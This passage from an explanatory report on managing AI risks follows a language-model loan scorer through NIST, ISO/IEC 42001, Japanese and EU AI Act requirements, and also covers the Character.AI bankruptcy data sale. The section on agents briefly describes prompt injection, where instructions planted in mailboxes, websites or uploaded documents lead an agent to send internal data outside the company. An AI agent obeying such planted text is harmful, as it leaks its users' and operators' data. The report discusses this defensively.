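Language models often choose among likely next words partly by chance, so two identical loan applications can receive different scores. In March 2026, the Japanese ministries added to their guidelines that an AI system may decide differently on different occasions under the same rules. If the bank's cut-off is 60, an application that scores 58 on one run and 61 on another fails the first time and passes the second.

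This variation also weakens testing. Suppose the firm runs 1,000 sound applications through the scorer once each, and it wrongly refuses 10. The scorer might refuse the same 10 people every time, which would suggest that it handles something about their applications badly. Or every applicant might have a 1 in 100 chance of being refused on each run, in which case the firm needs a way to make the scores steadier. The firm can tell these cases apart only by running each application several times.

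Investigators face a similar problem after a complaint. They may enter the same application again, get a correct answer and conclude that nothing was wrong. Unless the firm kept the original input and output, it may be unable to show what happened.

### Many services that share one model

NIST uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for situations where many organisations use the same model to make important decisions and so are liable to fail together. NIST's examples include lending.

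Suppose an applicant tries three banks, each of which wrongly refuses 1 in 100 people. If the banks' mistakes are unrelated, the chance of three wrongful refusals is 1 in a million. If all three banks use the same scorer with the same settings, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100, because the scorer would make the same mistake at each bank. For real banks, the chance would probably be somewhere in between, since their forms and cut-offs differ. But each bank would still see an error rate of 1 in 100, so none of them could detect the shared mistakes from its own records.

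An outage could spread in the same way. Ten scoring firms might compete for customers but all rent their models from one developer. A bank that bought from two of them as a precaution would lose both if the developer's service stopped.

Shelby argues that rules about trustworthiness do not deal with this risk. A scorer can be accurate, fair and well documented even if the bank has no way to carry on without it. UK financial regulators instead ask how long a bank could tolerate losing an important service. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee named reliance on a few AI suppliers as a potential risk to the whole financial system.

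The size of the danger is uncertain. A November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that about three quarters of UK financial firms used AI, but only about a sixth of uses involved the kind of model behind chatbots. Those figures are two years old, and they do not show how many firms relied on the same supplier.

### When the provider goes out of business

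Neither official list includes the failure of the provider itself. Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, shows why including it would be useful. According to HWSW's *A gyerekek adatain kívül mindent kiárusított a Character.AI*, investors once valued the company at more than a billion dollars. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records. By then it faced private lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm.

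A bankrupt AI provider may sell its users' private conversations to pay its creditors. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, reports that Character.AI's proposed bankruptcy sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with characters posing as therapists and doctors. The buyer would receive the chats, along with users' internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given some users.

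The states' attorneys general, their chief legal officers, objected. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's 48-page draft contract for bidders included none of the nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia. One bidder, Smirks and Pangs, then signed a contract for $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the sale depended on a court order transferring the chats without asking users for consent again, and that the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed.

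By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. They pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. They also said the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data. California's attorney general called the plan illegal. In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Giella quotes Maryland's attorney general urging the court to change the terms of the auction.

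In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney agreed to pay a further $20 million, partly to license some of the company's intellectual property. The company said the new owner was committed to its safety standards, and HWSW reports that the sale excluded children's data. In early December, the states were still objecting ahead of a court hearing.

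The states' pressure may have helped protect the children's data, but adults' data did not get the same protection. While it is still solvent, a provider could reduce this risk by deleting conversations it no longer needs, so that they cannot be sold in a bankruptcy. It could also promise customers that any buyer must accept the same privacy terms, although a bankruptcy court might not enforce the promise.

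Character.AI's users could at least expect the service to continue, but a provider may also close suddenly. If the scoring firm did, the bank would have to assess about 200 applications by hand every working day, with staff who may not have done so for years. The firm's files on past applicants might also be up for sale.

### What agents add

The Japanese guidelines now cover AI agents. They define an agent as a system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal" (Oh-Ebashi's translation). The loan scorer only gives advice, but an agent might request missing documents, order a credit report and pay out the loan. A loan officer can still catch the scorer's mistake, whereas an agent may have paid out the money before anyone notices an error. The ministries give the examples of an agent ordering goods or deleting files when nobody intended it to.

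Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step wrong 1 time in 100, and the errors are independent, a 20-step task has about an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Some agents will notice and correct a mistake, while others will base later steps on it.

Agents are easier to attack because they read from more places and have more power. An attacker could leave instructions in any mailbox, website or database connected to an agent. The ministries warn that an attacker could manipulate an agent into sending internal data outside the company. They advise providers to give agents only the permissions they need, limit the tools they can reach, and have a person make important decisions.

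Asking an agent to explain its decisions is a poor safeguard. The ministries caution that the reasons a language model gives for a decision are a plausible explanation, not a description of how it reached the decision. They also expect interactions between agents to become too fast for people to supervise, and suggest that AI systems may have to monitor each other. This is a proposal for future work, and the monitoring systems could also be faulty.

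### Which risks are measured and which are conjecture

A provider can measure some risks in its own service. The scoring firm can use applications for which it knows the right answers to count errors, compare groups of applicants and see how much the scores vary. This gives it measured rates, though they apply only to that service and those applicants.

For leaks, fraud and over-reliance, the public evidence consists mostly of individual cases, which show that the harm can happen but not how often. The Japanese ministries point providers to the AI Incident Database, which lists more than 2,000 incidents, and to an OECD monitor that analyses over 150,000 English-language news articles a day. Such collections depend on press coverage, so they omit near misses that companies don't disclose. They also rarely show how many people used a service without trouble.

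Other listed risks are more speculative. No source discussed here documents many lenders failing together because they shared a language model, or networks of agents running out of control. NIST noted in 2024 that many studies had projected AI's effects on jobs, but fewer had examined generative AI. It also described the science of measuring AI risks as generally immature. Irigoyen and colleagues likewise find that methods for assessing these risks often remain theoretical or suit only one field.

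A provider can justify a cheap precaution even when the risk is conjectural. The bank can keep a simple scorecard ready as a substitute without knowing how likely its scorer is to disappear. A lack of reported cases of silent degradation should not reassure a provider, because a decline that nobody notices will not appear in any database.

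## How is guidance on AI risk management built?

Once a provider has listed its risks, guidance on risk management helps it decide which to deal with first, who will do the work and how to tell whether it helped. The main documents break broad aims such as fairness into smaller tasks. They differ in how detailed those tasks are and in whether anyone outside the firm reviews the result.

### NIST's framework

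NIST released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (*AI RMF 1.0*) in January 2023, after Congress called for one in a 2020 law. The first part explains how to think about AI risks and lists the properties of trustworthy systems. The second part, the "core", divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

"Govern" covers the firm as a whole, including its policies and who is responsible for what. The other functions can apply to a single system. To map the loan scorer, the firm would write down what it is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. To measure it, the firm would test how often those things happen. To manage it, the firm would decide which risks to treat, treat them and keep watching.

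The functions split into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which describes a result to achieve. One subcategory under "measure" is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented what it found. A companion playbook suggests actions for each subcategory. Using it, the scoring firm might decide to compare wrongful refusals by age and ethnic group every three months.

The framework sets no limit on the gap between groups. Under "map", the organisation determines and documents its own risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to bear. It should also document the residual risks to its customers and end users. People who did not build the system should help assess it, but they can be colleagues from another department.

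A *profile* applies the core to one technology or sector. NIST's generative AI profile, for example, covers 12 risks. NIST also plans a profile for critical infrastructure, and says in its April 2026 concept note that this profile will help operators communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers. The US government counts financial services as critical infrastructure, so a bank might one day use the profile to write its contract with the scoring firm.

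The concept note gives examples of features that such a contract could specify. One is a "bill of materials" listing an AI system's components. Another is graceful degradation, where a system in difficulty does less and alerts a supervisor. For instance, if the rented model stopped responding, the loan scorer would pass applications to the bank's officers instead of guessing. The profile does not exist yet. According to NIST's *Concept Note* page, the institute is setting up a mailing list and a discussion channel to gather suggestions.

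NIST is also revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST says the revision is in progress, but it had not released a draft by early December 2026. The instruction does not mention bias or discrimination, so fairness may remain one of the trustworthy properties. Either way, a lender's duties under US discrimination law do not depend on the framework. A firm that has organised its records around version 1.0 has little reason to stop using them while it waits for the revision.

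### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

A firm can obtain a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of arrangements a firm uses to run its AI work, which Irigoyen and colleagues summarise as policy, roles, objectives and continuous improvement.

The firm works through a repeating cycle. It identifies its stakeholders and their needs, sets an AI policy and assesses its risks. It separately assesses how its systems could affect individuals and society. It then chooses controls, puts them into practice, audits itself and has senior managers review the results. It addresses problems found in the audit in the next cycle.

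An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, suppliers and information for customers. The firm compares its chosen controls with this list and writes a *statement of applicability*, which gives its reasons for including or excluding each one. For example, one control gives outsiders a way to report harm caused by a system. The scoring firm might exclude it because applicants can complain to the bank. An auditor should question that reason, since a complaint that stops at one bank will not help the other nine that use the scorer.

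An independent certification body issues the certificate after reading the firm's documents, interviewing staff and sampling records. The certificate attests that the management system met the standard at the time of the audit, not that the scorer is accurate. The auditors check that the firm has a process for measuring errors, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. Meeting the standard also does not give a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act.

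A certificate can also cover only part of a firm's business. If the scoring firm has certified only its letter-drafting service, the certificate gives the bank no assurance about the scorer. The bank should therefore ask to see the scope and the statement of applicability too.

ISO/IEC 23894 gives more detailed advice on identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating AI risks. It follows ISO 31000, the general risk management standard. Irigoyen and colleagues list both ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 under "certifiable", but ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so a certificate has to be based on ISO/IEC 42001.

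### Japan's guidelines

The Japanese ministries divide their guidelines into "why", "what" and "how". The "why" is three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The "what" is the ten common principles and further duties for each role. The "how" is in a separate appendix.

A provider can trace an aim from a broad value to a specific duty. For example, the value of diversity and inclusion supports the principle of fairness, under which the provider has a duty to look for bias in its data and settings. For each duty, the ministries' appendix gives points to consider, specific methods and further reading. It also includes a planning worksheet. Before using it, the provider decides who will be responsible, and it writes in a date for the next review. The ministries expect providers to adapt the worksheet and use only the items they need.

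The guidelines also describe a firm-wide cycle called agile governance. The firm analyses the benefits and risks of a planned service, including whether society is likely to accept it, and decides whether to go ahead. If so, it sets goals, designs a management system to meet them, runs the system and evaluates it. It then analyses the risks again. The ministries prefer this to fixed procedures because social change keeps altering the goals. The appendix breaks the cycle into "behavioural goals", such as considering the opinions of outside stakeholders, and illustrates them with accounts from ten companies and the city of Kobe, as well as invented cases.

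The table lists the provider's own duties, with an example of how the scoring firm might carry out each one. The labels come from the ministries, and the numbers refer to the common principles.

| Item | Duty | Example in the loan service |
|---|---|---|
| **Before launch** | | |
| P-2 i | Ensure proper performance under expected conditions and minimise harm | Test the scorer on realistic applications; stop it from scoring incomplete ones |
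| P-2 ii | Keep to the uses the developer expects; check how customers' conditions differ; use accurate data; set out precautions | Check that the model developer permits lending decisions |
| P-3 i | Examine bias in data, settings and connected services; evaluate inputs and outputs regularly | Compare wrongful refusals between groups |
| P-4 i | Build in privacy protection | Let officers open only their own applicants' files |
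| P-5 i | Build in security | Remove hidden text from uploaded documents |
| P-6 i | Document the system's architecture and data processing | Record how the model's answer becomes a score |
| **After launch** | | |
| P-2 ii | Periodically verify that the service is used for proper purposes | Find out whether the bank now uses an overdraft scorer for mortgages |
| P-4 ii | Collect information on privacy violations and prevent repeats | Trace how one applicant's payslip reached another's file |
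| P-5 ii | Follow new methods of attack and deal with vulnerabilities | Test the scorer against newly reported attacks |
| P-6 ii | Provide information on the use of AI, proper uses, risks, failures, incidents and updates | Tell the bank why the firm changed the model |
| P-7 i | Alert business users to the dangers of poor input data and of entering personal data | Warn officers not to paste in medical letters |
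| P-7 ii | Draw up a service agreement and present a privacy policy | State how long the firm keeps applications |

No provider items cover the human-centric principle, education, fair competition or innovation. Providers are expected to follow the common text on those subjects.

The division into before and after launch is loose. The pre-launch list includes regular evaluation for bias, although much of that can happen only once the service is running. More importantly, the post-launch list does not include measuring accuracy again. The ministries do expect the business user to confirm that the service is working as specified. In the loan example, the bank must therefore notice a silent decline in accuracy, even though the scoring firm can compare results from ten banks. The firm could miss the decline if it did only what was on its own lists.

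Besides agents, version 1.2 defines "physical AI", which uses sensors and acts on its surroundings without human intervention, as a delivery robot does. Its definition of an agent is broad because a footnote includes systems with only "a certain degree of autonomy". A loan scorer that requested missing payslips by itself might qualify. Oh-Ebashi reports that the appendix recommends limited permissions and human decisions, and also advises firms to consider what data remains in the hardware of such systems. The provider's list has no separate item on agents, so a firm that reads only that list will miss this advice.

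The ministries have also prepared a draft handbook for firms new to AI governance and a chatbot that looks up the passages relevant to a firm's role. Both should help small firms, which may struggle with a main text and nine appendices.

### The Hiroshima principles and Singapore's advice on agents

The Japanese guidelines incorporate the Hiroshima principles, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies agreed on in 2023. Eleven were written for organisations that develop the most advanced AI. These principles include assessing risks throughout a system's life, publishing its capabilities and limits, and sharing information about incidents. A twelfth, on responsible use, applies to everyone involved with AI.

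Other businesses should apply the eleven principles "when and as relevant and appropriate". Fixing vulnerabilities after launch is clearly relevant to the scoring firm, but the firm could reasonably leave research on society-wide risks to others. A code of conduct for developers suggests actions for each principle, such as rewarding people who report weaknesses. Developers can publish reports on how they follow the code.

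IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, has written guidance specifically for AI agents. It suggests using identity management and access controls to make an agent's actions traceable and controllable. It also warns that an agent's autonomy and the number of parties involved can blur accountability, so an organisation should define responsibilities internally and with its vendors. If an agent paid out a loan by mistake, the bank could then find out which agent had acted and with whose permission, and its contract with the scoring firm would show which of them was responsible.

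### What the documents share

The same steps recur in guidance from countries with very different laws. The Australian government's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2026) lists six practices, most of which have a counterpart in other countries' guidance.

| Task | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | Japan | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide who is responsible | Govern | Leadership and roles | Designation of responsible persons | Decide who is accountable |
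| Understand the use and the people affected | Map | Context and impact assessment | Environment and risk analysis | Understand impacts and plan accordingly |
| Assess and reduce risks | Measure and manage | Risk assessment and treatment | Goal setting and system design | Measure and manage risks |
| Check the results | Measure and manage | Monitoring and internal audit | Evaluation | Test and monitor |
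| Inform others | Part of all four functions | Controls on information | Transparency and accountability | Share essential information |

Australia's sixth practice is to maintain human control, which the other three documents treat as one safeguard among several.

Because of this overlap, a firm does not need a separate system for each country. The scoring firm can test its model once and file the results under NIST's "measure", Japan's item P-3 and the relevant ISO control. NIST and the Japanese ministries publish comparisons with other frameworks that help firms match these requirements.

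### Where they differ

NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both let an organisation decide what risk is acceptable, the first by setting its own tolerance and the second by setting its own criteria. The Japanese ministries aim for a level of risk acceptable to stakeholders, such as loan applicants, but the corresponding behavioural goal is only to consider outside opinions. A firm could read the applicants' objections, disagree with them and still meet the goal.

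Guidance varies in whether outsiders check that firms follow it. Nobody inspects a firm's use of NIST's framework, and Japanese providers fill in a checklist themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 involves an outside auditor, but the firm pays for the audit and chooses its scope.

OCC (2026), a framework from the US regulator of national banks, helps examiners evaluate how banks use AI, including in credit decisions. It covers testing, internal audit, independent challenge and vendor risk. An examiner could ask the bank for evidence about the scorer, and the bank would have to get it from the scoring firm. Providers may therefore need to follow voluntary guidance in practice, even if no regulator supervises them.

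The OCC calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", which could mislead readers into thinking that its document is about a future technology. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that a White House order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated the day after the order, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

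All of these documents recommend more effort for greater risks. According to Oh-Ebashi, the Japanese guidelines now advise firms to sort their uses of AI into levels such as high, medium and low, and to plan measures for each level. The guidelines refer firms to the EU's list of high-risk uses to help with the sorting, but the firm still chooses the level and the measures.

Canada's federal government gives its own departments less choice. Irigoyen and colleagues report that a department that wants to automate decisions about people must first answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about safeguards. The answers determine which of four levels the system is assigned to. The lowest level requires basic documentation, while the highest, which covers decisions such as parole, requires external peer review, plain-language explanations, a human who can override the system and a new certification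 every year.

A fixed scale makes it harder for an organisation to understate its own risks, although the department still answers the questions itself. A fixed scale can also give unusual cases the wrong rating. The flexible documents avoid that problem, but they let the firm choose its own rating, and the firm saves money if the rating is low.

### One entry in a risk register

A risk register is a table in which an organisation records each risk, the response to it and who is responsible. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft written for NIST, explains how registers of technology risks can feed into a single profile of the risks to the whole enterprise. The draft covers every kind of information technology.

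Suppose the scoring firm has improved its scorer, which now wrongly refuses 0.4 per cent of the bank's 50,000 applications instead of 1 per cent. The firm and the bank might write this entry together:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The scorer underrates sound applicants with irregular income, and the bank refuses them |
| People harmed | Loan applicants |
| Likelihood | 0.4% of 50,000 applications, or 200 people a year |
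| Severity | Ranges from the inconvenience of a refused overdraft to the loss of a house |
| Control | Loan officers reread every refusal and catch 60% of the errors, or 120 people a year |
| Residual risk | 80 people a year |
| Evidence | 4 errors in a test of 1,000 applications; officers caught 30 of 50 known errors |
| Responsible | Scoring firm's product manager for the scorer; bank's head of lending for the review |
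| Act if | A quarterly sample shows more than 0.6% wrongly refused, or officers catch fewer than half |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or before any change of model |

A risk register can easily leave out harm to the people affected. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), which announces the draft, recommends describing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. These terms mostly cover losses to the organisation. If the bank earns $500 on a typical loan, 80 wrongful refusals a year cost it $40,000, which would put them near the bottom of its list of risks. They would matter more to an applicant who loses a house, so the register should count harm to applicants separately from the cost to the bank.

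A complete entry in the register shows what reducing errors would take, but someone still has to decide whether 80 errors a year are acceptable. Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 applications a year, and a second officer could reread each refusal in ten minutes and catch half of the remaining errors. That would take about 1,670 hours a year and spare 40 people a wrongful refusal, or roughly 42 hours of work for each person. The bank might think this worthwhile for mortgages but excessive for small overdrafts.

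It is also unclear who that should be. The scoring firm controls the 0.4 per cent error rate, and the bank controls how many of those errors its officers catch, currently 60 per cent. If the bank cut its staff and the officers caught only 30 per cent, errors affecting 140 people would be missed instead of 80, although the scorer had not changed. Each company could then blame the other. They can agree on a limit and share the responsibility for meeting it, but the applicants may again have no say.

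The figures are also less certain than they look, because they are based on few errors. Four errors in 1,000 applications is 0.4 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.0 per cent, or from 55 to 510 people a year before review. The officers' catch rate, based on 50 errors, could be anywhere from 45 to 74 per cent. Combining the best and worst ends of both ranges, the residual risk could be as low as 15 people a year or as high as 280.

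If a larger test found 40 errors in 10,000 applications, the estimate would still be 0.4 per cent, but the range before review would narrow to about 140 to 270 people. The larger test would not protect the firm against a change in who applies, because it uses past applicants. It would also require knowing which refusals were wrong. Repayment records cannot show that, so experienced officers would have to judge the test cases, and they also make mistakes.

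### Whether likelihood should be multiplied by severity

Many firms replace such figures with scores. They rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, so the worst risks score 25. This makes very different risks easy to compare, but multiplying the ratings can give misleading results.

Suppose the firm gives a likelihood of 5 to anything that happens at least once a month, and a likelihood of 2 to something expected once in ten years. Wrongful refusals happen every week and the firm rates their severity as 2, so they score 5 × 2 = 10. A leak of all 50,000 applicants' files might rate 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, so it also scores 10. But the leak would affect an average of 5,000 people a year, and the refusals 80. The scores are equal because of where the firm drew the lines between its ratings, so they cannot be used to judge whether a leaked file is as bad as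 a lost loan.

The same method can make a useful control look worthless. The officers' review cuts the number of people the bank wrongly refuses from 200 a year to 80. Both figures are well above one a month, so likelihood stays at 5 and the score at 10. A manager looking for savings could conclude from the register that the review achieves nothing.

Scores also don't show who bears the harm or how certain the estimate is. The score is 10 whether the 80 people are spread across the country or live in one district, and whether the estimate comes from 10,000 test cases or a guess. Irigoyen and colleagues add that AI risks are especially hard to assess because they are abstract, have several dimensions and depend on the technology, the context and the scale of use.

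Defenders of scoring can reply that it is only meant to rank risks roughly. A firm with 60 risks cannot run a large test for each one, and it has no data on many of them. The scoring firm may never have had a leak, so "unlikely but very severe" is about all it can honestly say. A simple scale also lets engineers, lawyers and sales staff discuss risks together and find out where they disagree. Some of the faults are easy to correct. For example, the firm could send every risk with a severity of 5 to senior management, whatever its total score.

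This is a good defence of scoring as a first step, but it does not justify keeping the score once better information exists. NIST's framework lets organisations use qualitative ratings and, where possible, quantitative measures. The scoring firm could keep the leak's score of 10 until it has better information, and manage wrongful refusals using the estimated number of people affected and the range around that estimate.

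## What does the EU AI Act require of high-risk AI services?

The EU AI Act sets a provider's duties according to how its service is used. A provider has many duties for a service that scores loan applications but few for one that drafts letters, even if both run on the same language model. Before selling the loan-scoring service, the provider must reduce its risks, test it, document it and declare that it complies with the Act. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026, so these duties start on 2 December 2027.

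### Four tiers of risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four tiers of risk. The Act bans practices with "unacceptable" risk, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It allows high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and CV sorting, under strict conditions. Limited-risk services must meet transparency requirements. The Act imposes no specific duties on most other AI, although every provider must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI.

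The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of services that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The letter-drafting service probably has to mark its output if it writes a whole letter from three notes. It doesn't have to if it only corrects spelling, because the Act exempts standard editing.

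Deployers have transparency duties too. For example, a company that publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. According to The Watcher Post's *AI Act, al via le linee guida sulla trasparenza* (2026), the Commission's guidelines explain when providers and deployers have to inform people. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reports that the Commission published them on 20 July, only 13 days before the duties began.

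The tiers can overlap. A chatbot that interviews and scores loan applicants would be high-risk and would also have to tell them it is not a person.

### How a service becomes high-risk

One kind of high-risk AI system is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under product safety law, or a safety component of such a product. Software that guides a surgical robot is an example.

The other way for an AI system to qualify as high-risk is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Only the uses named under each area count. Under employment, for example, the list includes systems that rank job candidates but not systems that book meeting rooms for recruiters.

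Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the matter properly;
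- prepare material for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their economic situation.

The scoring firm can classify its loan service in six steps.

1. **Is it an AI system?** Yes. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a text of the Act as amended, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions or recommendations.
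2. **Does the Act apply to this firm?** Yes, if it sells the service in the EU. A firm in Tokyo is also covered if a bank uses its scores in the EU.
3. **Is the practice banned?** No. Lenders may assess whether people can repay. But a scorer that marked applicants down for conduct in unrelated parts of their lives might count as social scoring.
4. **Is it part of a regulated product?** No.
5. **Is the use on the list?** Yes. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the entry, which covers systems meant to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score". A service that scores only companies would fall outside it.
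6. **Does the exemption apply?** No. The scorer profiles applicants, and its scores are meant to influence the bank's decisions.

Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, having a loan officer make the final decision does not affect the classification of the firm's system, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. The list excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, but William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* reports that if the firm adds a fraud detector, the whole system stays high-risk unless the detector is a separate system with its own purpose.

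The exemption could cover a tool that only sorts uploaded files into payslips, bank statements and identity papers. The firm would have to write down why the tool qualifies before selling it, and register the tool in an EU database. The 2026 amendment removed the summary of the firm's reasons from the database entry, so the public can see which exemption the firm has claimed but not why. An authority can still request the full assessment.

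The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the final version will not be binding.

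### Managing the risks

The scoring firm's first duty is to run a risk management system throughout the scorer's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the firm must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. Once the scorer is in use, the firm must also evaluate any new risks that monitoring data reveal.

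The firm must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally give the bank information and, where appropriate, training. This means it cannot just warn the bank about a flaw in the scorer that it could have fixed. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so the firm need not plan for the bank closing its lending department.

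The Act requires that the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The provider makes this judgement first, and an authority may later disagree.

*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes making this judgement with a principle from safety law, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On the usual reading of that principle, a firm must keep reducing a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose that retraining the scorer for people with irregular income would cost €20,000 and prevent 50 wrongful refusals a year. That is €400 per refusal prevented, counting only the first year, so the firm would have to do it. If the same work prevented only one refusal a year, the firm could probably decline to do it.

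The proposal would give firms and authorities something definite to argue about, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording on design, because "technically feasible" makes no allowance for cost. Defenders could point to another paragraph of Article 9, which calls for an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures. Until a court decides, a firm that rejects a feasible improvement because of cost should record its calculation.

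Article 9 is stricter about testing. The firm must choose its measures and limits before it tests, and finish testing before it sells the scorer. For example, it might limit wrongful refusals to 0.6 per cent of all applicants and 1 per cent of any age group. If the test then shows 0.4 per cent overall but 1.3 per cent among people over 60, the scorer has failed, and the firm cannot quietly raise the limit. However, the firm chooses the limits itself, and the Act requires only that they be appropriate to the scorer's purpose.

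### Data, records and instructions

Article 10 sets standards for the data that providers use to train and test high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also check the data for bias that could lead to discrimination and consider where people will use the system. For example, old loan files from Munich may not suit a bank in rural Portugal.

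The firm then writes technical documentation that would let an authority assess the scorer, and keeps it up to date. The scorer must record events automatically, and the firm must keep these logs for at least six months if they are under its control. Six months may be too short for a lender, because a borrower who should not have received a loan may make the first eight monthly payments and miss the ninth. A firm that kept logs only for the minimum period would by then have deleted the record of how the scorer reached its answer.

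The instructions for the bank must state the scorer's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where appropriate, they must also state how well it performs for particular groups. If the scorer wrongly refuses part-time workers more often than others, the bank should be able to read this in the instructions before it advertises to them.

### Oversight, accuracy and security

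The firm must design the scorer so that people can oversee it effectively. Loan officers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. Showing them only the score would hardly be enough. For example, the firm could show the score only after the officer has recorded a first opinion.

The Act sets no minimum share of errors that the officers must catch. They caught 60 per cent in the earlier example, but a well-designed screen might satisfy the provider's duty even if tired officers caught only 30 per cent. The bank has its own duty to assign competent people.

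Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. A system that scores applications must also withstand attempts to manipulate it, such as hidden text in an application. A product that falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets its requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

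### Declaring that the scorer complies

The firm brings these duties together in a quality management system, which consists of its written policies and procedures for design, testing, data, record-keeping and responsibility. The firm then carries out a conformity assessment, in which it checks the scorer and its procedures against the Act.

A firm that provides a credit scoring system assesses for itself whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking, and registers itself and the system in the EU database. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to do this, but credit scoring systems don't. People outside the firm might not examine its files until an authority investigates a complaint.

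The table shows what the firm should have in its files by then.

| Duty | What the scoring firm holds |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Hazards and estimates; measures taken; reasons for accepting the remaining risk; test limits dated before the tests |
| Data (Article 10) | Origin of each data set; known gaps; results of bias checks |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Description of the scorer and how the firm built it; plan for monitoring it after sale |
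| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Automatic records of the scorer's operation |
| Instructions (Article 13) | Every version sent to the banks |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Assessment of the oversight measures that the scorer needs |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Signed and dated test reports; security measures |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Written policies and procedures; list of who is responsible for what |
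| Conformity assessment (Articles 43 and 47) | Signed declaration of conformity |
| Registration (Article 49) | Copy of the database entry |

Apart from the logs, the firm must keep its main documents available to authorities for ten years after the scorer goes on the market. It also has to monitor the scorer in use and report serious incidents.

### Penalties and costs

Fines for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For breaches of most other duties, including those for high-risk systems, the limits are €15 million or 3 per cent. A company that gives authorities misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent. Authorities can also order a provider to withdraw its system.

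The higher of the two limits applies to large companies, and the lower one to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). If the scoring firm is an SME with a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine for neglecting risk management is €600,000. Except for banned practices, the 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", which are companies that have just outgrown the SME category. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now risks a fine of up to €3 million for the same breach, down from €15 million.

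Estimates of the cost of complying vary. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives a figure of €23,850 to €40,400 per system and attributes it to the Commission without naming the document. The figure applies to systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules. Mills expects higher costs for other systems, which would include the loan scorer, because their providers have fewer existing controls to build on.

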